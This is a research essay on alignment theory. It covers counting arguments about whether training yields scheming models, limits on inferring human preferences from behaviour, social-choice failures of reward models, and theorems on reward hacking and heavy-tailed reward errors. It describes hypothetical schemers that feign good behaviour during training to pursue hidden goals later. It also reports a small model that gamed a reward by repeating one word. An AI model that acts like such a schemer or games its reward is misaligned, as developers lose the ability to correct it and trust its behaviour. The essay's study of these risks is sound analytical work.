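A scheming model behaves well in training to serve hidden aims later. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting such models. A model that earns high rewards without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants to make paperclips or prove theorems, it has a reason to behave well during training, so that developers will deploy it with that goal intact. Among models that earn high rewards, there are thus "more" schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

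Carlsmith trusts a vaguer version of the counting argument more. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high rewards, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training will avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning implies that networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorises its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one of them, other things equal.

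Their main example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trained on 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561.

Belrose and Pope report that standard mathematical software couldn't compute what share of the functions that fit the training problems also get more than half of the other problems right. The share is about 1 in 10^185,000,000 by a rough hand calculation. Networks trained on addition problems do generalise to new ones, which nobody would ever see if training picked uniformly at random from the functions that fit.

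The counting argument is also wrong about the effect of width. Wider networks usually generalise better in practice, but the argument implies that they should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of which fail on new data.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, though a defender of counting might doubt this. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, although nearby parameter settings fitted the training data about as well and scored below 53%, where chance was 50%.

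Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random straight line drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we randomly choose its two ends, 1/2 if we randomly choose its distance from the centre and 1/4 if we randomly choose its midpoint. The answer depends on what the draw is uniform over, as it does for a uniform draw of networks.

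Counting goals makes the most sense if a model has what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves whatever goal is in it. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because such flexibility takes resources and a network can do better by specialising. On their view, a goal is just a way of describing patterns in a network's behaviour. They may be right about current networks, but their case against the count doesn't depend on it, because even if a network had a goal slot, we would need to know how training fills it.

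The addition example refutes the strict version of the argument, since none of that version's premises excludes the example. The vaguer version is harder to refute. To answer it, we need a reason to think that training avoids schemers. We have an excellent reason to think it avoids memorisation, because researchers tested the networks on new data and spent decades discarding architectures and training methods that failed such tests. Nobody has been able to select against scheming so thoroughly, because a schemer would pass the same tests.

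### Counting parameter settings or programs

Commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said that his own arguments had always been about parameter settings or programs (reported in Turner 2024, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*). Counting settings can give a different result from counting functions, even for a single unit. Suppose a unit's inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. There are four possible pairs of inputs and 16 ways to label them, so a uniform draw of functions gives each labelling a probability of about 6%. If we instead draw b, w₁ and w₂ uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability is about 27% that the unit always outputs "yes" and about 2% that it outputs "yes" only when both inputs are 1.

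Now suppose the training data contain every pair except (1, 1), all labeled "yes". Half of the functions that fit these data also output "yes" for (1, 1), but about 93% of the parameter settings that fit do. Counting settings therefore predicts that the unit will usually continue the pattern. Goldblum and colleagues cite proofs that networks with several layers and yes/no inputs also tend to give most inputs the same label.

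Programs work similarly. Suppose we fill 100 bits of memory at random. A program that uses 30 of the bits and ignores the rest will run in 2⁷⁰ of the possible cases, and one that uses 60 will run in only 2⁴⁰. The simpler program is about a billion times as likely. Solomonoff's prior, a theoretical model of ideal learning, weights programs this way. This kind of count doesn't predict that networks will only memorise, so the addition example is not an objection to it.

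One commenter explained how such a count might still favour schemers. A program with one particular goal has to specify it. A schemer can pursue whatever goal the random bits in some part of its memory happen to describe, which leaves those bits free. To make this more exact, suppose the intended goal takes g bits to specify. Suppose also that scheming takes s bits of extra machinery, for example to work out when to stop cooperating. Schemers then outnumber models with the intended goal by

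2^(g − s) to 1.

If g is 50, the odds are about a million to one in favour of schemers when s is 30 and about a million to one against them when s is 70.

The commenter thought the extra machinery would matter little in a powerful AI system, which would need to plan ahead and be capable of deception anyway. But the same reasoning could make g small, because a model that has learned from human text what helpfulness is might need only a few bits to refer to it. Scheming also takes extra computation, since a schemer has to track both what is true and what it is pretending. The commenter accepted this as evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak. Nobody knows g or s for a real network, or even which is larger.

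Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, but a guess of about 60% is very reliable, because the tosses make values near 60% far more probable than the rest. Defenders of the count replied that misaligned goals would still outweigh intended ones under every reasonable weighting they could think of. That may be true, but it is a judgement about inductive bias that the number of possible goals does little to support.

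Turner rejected both of Hubinger's versions. He thought Solomonoff's prior was irrelevant to neural networks, and he said Hubinger himself agreed that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to argue the other version effectively. The criticism of Solomonoff's prior is a little too strong, since GPT-3's probabilities for number sequences fell with complexity roughly as that prior does. But a similar preference among short number sequences is far from enough to predict which goals a network will learn.

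### What the volume of parameter space predicts

The share of parameter settings that compute a function is called its volume. Volume can predict what training will produce only if gradient descent tends to find functions with large volume, and there is some evidence that it does. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised well without gradient-based training. They conclude that good solutions are easy to find mainly because the architecture gives them a large volume, and that the training algorithm's biases matter less. Turner also thinks it is far better to measure volume than to count functions.

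In principle, researchers could estimate the probability of scheming by drawing network settings at random, keeping those that do well in training and checking what share of them scheme. They can do something like this for very small networks, but not for a large language model, because a random setting would practically never produce even fluent text. They would also need a reliable way to recognise a schemer.

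The starting point is another problem for counting arguments, because reinforcement learning changes a network that has already been pretrained. The chance that it produces a schemer depends on which weight settings it can reach from there and how likely it is to reach each one. That chance could be very different from the share of all possible settings that produce a schemer.

In a discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one participant imagined every possible assignment of values to the weights of an enormous language model. Some assignments would produce a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The post's author compared this to counting DNA sequences. Only a tiny fraction of the sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The other participant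 had already said that the main task is to find out how the details of training change the odds, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest.

### Why scheming could still be likely

Belrose and Pope end by putting the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously scheme at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their refutation of the counting argument doesn't justify such a low figure. It removes one reason to expect scheming, but estimating the probability still requires other evidence.

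They do offer some positive evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They also argue that networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. These points are worth taking seriously, but they are brief, and the second has less force for models that reason in writing before they act, because they can spread a long chain of reasoning over thousands of tokens.

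The success of networks on new data is also weaker evidence here than it looks. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with the 16 possible strings of four binary digits, where the correct label is the first digit. If the training data are the eight strings that begin with 0, every training label is 0, and the simplest function that fits always outputs 0. That function is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If the training strings were selected at random, the simplest function that fits would probably be the right one. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps only if the training data include cases where the intended rule and simpler rules give different answers.

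Developers can often add such cases. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though many strange goals would have fitted the new levels equally well. This worked because an agent that heads for the end of the level behaves differently from one that wants the coin when the coin is elsewhere. A competent schemer, however, would behave as intended in any case it took to be part of training, so adding cases would not give the developers a mistake to correct.

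Turner's conclusion is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. He argued that the count provides almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning will produce a schemer, and he explicitly excluded systems that developers train to act as autonomous agents. When a commenter described long reinforcement learning that rewards task outcomes, Turner agreed that it "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. Such training has since become standard for leading models. How likely it is to produce a schemer depends on what the rewards reinforce and what the models had already learned, and we can't determine either by counting possible networks.

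## Impossibility results about learning what people want

A no-free-lunch problem also arises when an AI system tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. Wolpert's theorem about labelled data matters little in practice, because learners can favour simple patterns and real data tend to contain them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that favouring simplicity doesn't solve the problem for human wants. Learning from many people is harder still because they disagree, and theorems about voting limit how well any method can combine their preferences.

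### Separating wants from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The learner has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the person's policy. To isolate the difficulty, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the whole policy, so observing the person for longer can't help.

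Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She can call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up. She calls. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | call |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | call |
| Ignores reward and always calls | 0 | 0 | call |

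If an assistant plays the next such hand for Alice and aims for the reward it has inferred, it will call in the first case, fold in the second and have no preference in the third.

The same construction works for a whole policy. With a rational planner, we can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. With an anti-rational planner, we reverse the signs. A planner that ignores reward and always produces the person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone rules none out. The paper calls its one-line proof trivial.

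The potential harm is large because, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, an assistant that always calls might be earning −1 when folding would have earned 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst possible loss to 1, and no policy can lower it further.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

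Suppose the learner measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy and adds only a few bits to the program, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the three degenerate pairs are little more than the policy and a short wrapper, such as "give a reward of 1 for following this policy". If the policy needs a million bits and each conversion needs 100, every pair needs at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100.

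Reversing the signs also makes the program only slightly longer. If a reward and a planner correctly describe what a person wants and how they plan, we can negate the reward and have the planner negate any reward it receives before using it. The behaviour stays the same, but the inferred wants are the exact opposite of the real ones.

This doesn't yet show that a learner that prefers simplicity would choose a wrong pair. Under Solomonoff's prior, a program that is 200 bits shorter gets about 10^60 times the weight, so if the intended pair were the shortest, it would easily outweigh the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, mainly because it contains information about bias that the policy lacks. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers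 affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair has to treat this as an error and paying more for better chocolate as a preference, while the policy includes both behaviors without distinguishing them.

A critic replied online that extra information needn't make a program longer. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe contain more information than a record of everything that happens, because they also determine what would have happened otherwise. They may still be the shortest way to generate that record. Similarly, if a brain has separate parts for values and planning, the intended pair could be the shortest program for its behaviour. Another participant said they would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they tried to maximise.

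The critic is right that the conjecture lacks a proof, so the paper's title overstates what its theorems prove. The problem with signs is harder to dismiss. Engineers who design controllers often minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and a program written one way isn't reliably shorter than a program written the other way. A learner that finds a number of this kind in its model of a person still needs a reason to think the person wants more of it rather than less.

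### Assumptions that a learner could start with

The result applies to a real AI system if the system learns only from behaviour and starts with no *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational.

Looking inside a person's head would sometimes help show what they want. In the original version of the poker example, Alice has a full house that only one possible hand can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, either because she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the program in Alice's head, and knew what its variables stood for, could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

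Asking Alice doesn't avoid the first assumption, because speech is behaviour too. If she says she wanted the money, the learner still has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is a reasonable normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

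A poor assumption about how people make mistakes can be worse than no assumption. Researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that their mistakes are random. Suppose someone wants to be asleep by eleven but stays up late on eight nights out of ten. A learner that makes this assumption, with temperature T = 1, infers that the person values staying up ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more than sleeping. A thousand more nights with the same pattern would only strengthen this conclusion. The learner can make a similar mistake about someone who buys a product because of a manipulative advertisement.

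A language model's training text is full of people explaining what others wanted and where they went wrong, and the model can't predict such text well without some grasp of how people make these judgements. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) takes the optimistic view that these models give reward functions commonsense knowledge that hand-written ones lack. If so, pretraining avoids the impossibility result, because the second bridge assumption is false. But it does so by bringing in normative assumptions that usually no one has chosen or checked.

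Human writing doesn't contain one agreed set of these assumptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite evidence that the values people report depend on the order of the questions.

There is little direct evidence about how well models make these inferences. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the preferences behind demonstrations of everyday tasks. The model was right about 63% of the time for preferences between options and 52% for preferences about sequences. After seeing someone wash fruit before cutting it, the model often skipped the washing. This is weak evidence about the theorem, because the model missed a pattern in the behaviour, whereas the theorem is about explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. A closer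 test would give the model descriptions of people whose habits conflict with their considered aims, and compare its conclusions with those of the people themselves and of judges from several cultures.

With reward models, developers write an assumption about human choice directly into the training objective. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

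where r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that people also judge a decision by what else could have happened. For example, a rater may prefer a careful decision that turned out badly to a reckless one that happened to succeed. A learner that reads this choice as a comparison of results will draw the wrong conclusion.

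### How fitting a reward model counts votes

Even if every comparison perfectly expressed what a rater wanted, a reward model would still have to combine raters who want different things. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about this in 1951. With at least two voters and at least three options, no rule for turning the voters' rankings into one group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

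- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a ranking whatever rankings the voters submit.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- **No dictator.** No voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on each pair of options sometimes fails to give a ranking. If three voters have the rankings X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

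*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to AI systems that learn from many people's feedback. A reward model ranks responses by their reward, so any way of fitting one to complete rankings must break at least one of the theorem's conditions. However, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that learning from human feedback differs from an election in ways that may affect how the classic results apply. For example, a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared.

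To see which condition fails, we can look at how the fitting works. Training minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of

ln(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))).

Suppose every rater compares every pair, and training can give each response any reward. At the minimum of the training loss, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. Predicted wins rise with reward, so ranking responses by reward is the same as ranking them by number of wins, which is called the *Borda count*.

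*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours once, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so red gets the highest reward although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

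If green had not been an option, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two, so the rule breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner, so a developer could affect the result by sampling many similar responses. Still, red is a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Arrow's theorem shows that we have to give up at least one of its conditions, but it doesn't show that independence is the wrong one to give up.

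### Two axioms and a linear reward

Later work asks whether reward models meet two more specific requirements:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every voter prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce it, the rewards follow that ranking.

The colours fail the second requirement, because the majority ranking is blue, red, green. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that the requirement holds if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair and no cycles, ranking by wins reproduces the labels, but the "majority" on each pair is then one person.

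The colours meet the first requirement, and so does any Borda count. If everyone prefers X to Y, then in each person's ranking X beats Y and every option that Y beats, so X has more wins.

This guarantee disappears if training can't set each reward freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, where a fixed embedding represents each response as a list of numbers and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The paper assumes that each voter also ranks responses by some weighted sum of these numbers, and proves that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both axioms.

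Here is a small case. Two of three raters care only about helpfulness and the third only about harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
| C | 3 | −4 | 0.55 |
| D | 4 | −6 | 0.86 |

All three raters prefer B to A, yet B has the lower reward. The fitted reward is about −0.07 times helpfulness minus 0.19 times harmlessness. The other five pairs, on which the raters split two to one, largely determine these weights because they involve much bigger differences. Most raters prefer the responses that happen to be more harmful, and the fall in harmlessness fits the votes better than the rise in helpfulness. A small negative weight on helpfulness improves the fit further. If each response's reward were fitted separately, B would be well above A, since B wins five votes and A wins two.

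Ge and colleagues used six responses in their own example. Their published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but correcting it doesn't change the result. They also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives each response a point for every other response it beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring response that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. So the theorem, unlike Arrow's, doesn't rule out satisfying all its axioms at once. It concerns the usual way of fitting rewards, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

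### Putting the architecture into the theorem

One objection to results about linear reward models is that real reward models are not linear. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, addressed this by proving theorems about richer reward models. These theorems include the architecture as a premise, so readers don't have to assume that a result about linear rewards carries over.

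They began with polynomials, which can include squares, products and higher powers of the numbers in the embedding. A quadratic could give the four responses in the table whatever rewards fit best, and so avoid the failure. But for polynomials of degree d, they construct an example with d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10. Two of the three voters rank responses by the first coordinate and the third by the second. The voters disagree about every pair but one. The proof has three steps:

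1. Put two of the responses in the same place, and work out which rewards would fit the votes best if training could choose them freely.
2. Position the other responses so that −x − y gives exactly these rewards and no other polynomial of degree d or less does, apart from adding a constant. Training must then produce this one.
3. Move one of the two coinciding responses slightly upwards on both coordinates. All three voters now prefer it to the other, but its reward falls. If the move is small enough, the best polynomial hardly changes, so the order remains wrong.

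Polynomials of any fixed degree can therefore violate both axioms. The November 2026 version of the paper extends the failure of Pareto optimality to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width d ≥ 2, again with three voters. The networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The reward is a surface made of flat pieces, and d units divide the plane into at most 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions. The example has d groups of responses, each large enough that at least three of its responses fall in the same region and fix the slope there. Producing d different slopes uses up all the units, so the network can't bend the surface near the pair that everyone agrees on.

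Applying this result to trained networks requires assuming much less than applying the power-seeking theorems does. The result is about neural networks, the loss can be the one developers use, and the failure is a reversed preference, which anyone can check for. The result also requires a finite limit on the size of the networks' parameters, which real networks always have.

The fixed width matters more. For every width, some set of responses causes the failure, but the number the construction needs grows from 27 for width 2 to about 1.5 million for width 100. A wide enough network could avoid the failure on a fixed set of comparisons, although rewards that fit each response separately might be a poor guide to new responses.

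The voters and responses are also artificial. The embedding has only two dimensions, and the voters agree on only one tiny difference. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters. It also assumes that the embedding stays fixed, whereas developers usually adjust a whole language model when they train a reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

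They think the axioms are most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. They also prove that fitting a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in the embedding evenly, as long as at least two voters differ. Majority consistency can still fail, but it isn't obviously desirable here, because with two groups of voters it requires the reward to switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's as the first group's share falls below 50%.

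### How often real preferences produce the failure

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured the failure on real preferences in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Their data came from groups of five people who had each ranked four AI-written statements on a debate topic. They sampled 500 of these groups, represented each of the 2,000 statements with a fixed embedding, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. They repeated the experiment with compressed embeddings.

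| Dimensions of the embedding | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 31.4% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| 768 (uncompressed) | 2.2% | 22.7% |

The failure thus occurs even when the voters aren't constructed to cause it, but reversals of unanimous preferences are fairly rare and become rarer with richer embeddings. This fits the theory, because a linear reward can produce any ranking of responses in general position if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of embedding dimensions.

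Nasipuri and colleagues also fitted linear rewards by a method that directly penalises reversals. With the full embedding, these rewards reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others. Since a much better linear reward existed, most of the Bradley–Terry reversals came from how that fit set its weights. Some may have come from the set-up, which limited every weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps. Many reversals of majority preferences are also less worrying, because even a perfect Borda count sometimes goes against a majority.

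These figures describe the comparisons used for fitting and a linear reward on a fixed embedding. They don't measure how often a reward model fitted by adjusting a whole language model would reverse a unanimous preference between new responses. Researchers could measure this by having several people judge pairs of new responses, keeping the pairs on which everyone agrees, and counting how many the reward model gets wrong. Even a low rate could matter if further training then pushes a language model toward responses the reward model overrates.

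## Theorems about optimising an imperfect reward

When developers train a language model against a reward model that overrates some responses, the measured reward may rise while quality stalls or falls. This is called reward hacking, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One theorem about reward hacking is very general, but we can conclude little from it about any particular training run. Another depends on a statistical property of the reward model's errors, which researchers have tried to measure.

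### Proxies that can't mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward, which represents what people want, with a proxy reward used in training. The proxy is *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot. Suppose cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 point each, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so it is worth at least as much as the other plan even if it skips the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

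Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads earns an average of half a point on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy, although less cleaning gets done.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Unhackable means that the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose an unhackable pair of rewards ranked policies differently and neither was constant. One reward, which we can call the first, must then give two policies A and B the same return while the second gives A a higher return. Since the first reward isn't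 constant, it gives some policy C a different return from A and B. If C's return is higher, a policy that follows C 1% of the time, or less if necessary, and B otherwise has a higher return than A under the first reward but still a lower one under the second. If C's return is lower, mixing C into A in the same way gives a policy with a lower return than B under the first reward but still a higher one under the second. In both cases the rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, which contradicts the assumption that they are unhackable.

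A policy that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the outcome, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies without memory. It still holds when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. However, for any finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring the policies to differ in more than one direction. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment.

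A training run produces one policy per update, so it visits only finitely many policies, and the impossibility theorem doesn't show that the proxy ranks any two of them in the wrong order. A language model also has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent don't fill any region of the space of all policies. The theorem requires a set that does. For smaller infinite sets, Skalse and colleagues give examples of some that allow an unhackable proxy and some that don't. None of this shows that a developer's proxy is safe, because the result about finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists.

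Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is some elaborate behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward that training would never find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reasonable proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a given reference policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful, depending on the starting policy and how training updates it.

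### The penalty for moving away from the start

Developers often try to limit reward hacking by keeping the trained model close to its starting point, where the reward model should be more accurate. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model gives answer x with probability P(x) and the starting model gives it with probability Q(x), the KL divergence is the average of

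ln(P(x)/Q(x))

over the trained model's answers. The unit is the nat. If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the starting model gave that answer one time in a million, it is about 13.8 nats. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

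*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether this penalty guarantees good results. It treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error of at least t falls as t grows. The error has a heavy tail if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), and a light tail otherwise.

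If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. For example, suppose the starting model gives an answer that the reward model overrates by at least t points with probability 1/t³. We can make such answers more common and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone:

| Size of error (t) | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average reward |
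|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | over 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | over 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | over 10 |

Shifting probability to overrated answers adds no real value if those answers are no better than the others. Suppose they are overrated by t. As t increases, the KL divergence falls because the probability needed on these answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm of how rare they were grows much more slowly than t. With a normally distributed error, that logarithm grows like t², so the method fails. If the standard deviation is 1, raising the average error by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

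Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is easy to misread, because the catastrophe in the theorem is that optimisation achieves nothing. In the last row, a user would get one wildly overrated answer in a million, and the model would otherwise be the same as before.

They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the best policy's true value as high as one likes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately prove that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure is useless or harmful.

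The heavy-tailed result shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, possibly along with true value. However, they deliberately produced the failure by training a small model with a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The model first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its answers were mostly that word, and its reward passed a billion.

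### Measuring the tails of reward models

The assumption connecting the theory to trained networks is that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. A model that reads a limited length of text can give only finitely many scores, so its errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, the theory's relevance depends on whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

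Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the chat model is a much more realistic starting point.

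Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only modestly above average, and the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^(−1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A policy with the same divergence could gain far more by giving only answers from the top 1 in 630,000 by reward. The search therefore found nothing like the rows in the table above.

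This is decent evidence about two fairly small models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of including something that happens one time in a million. The experiments also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but the true value and the error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out.

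In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tails heavier by raising the scores to a high power. Training with a KL penalty then first improved the answers and later made them much worse, as judged by a stronger reward model. The transformation preserves the ranking of answers, so the collapse came from the heavier tail. A Rényi penalty, which penalises large increases in the probability of particular answers more severely than KL does, gave steadier results.

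They also trained a model to attack a recent reward model by feeding it token sequences directly. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A reward model's scores can thus look light-tailed on ordinary text but heavy-tailed under a harder search for its mistakes, so developers would have to repeat the measurement as training proceeds. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) similarly estimates the tail separately for each prompt when choosing among finished answers.

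### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

Light tails alone are not enough to show that a reward is safe to optimise. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising small reward models eventually made answers worse, and suggest that dependence between error and true value explains the result.

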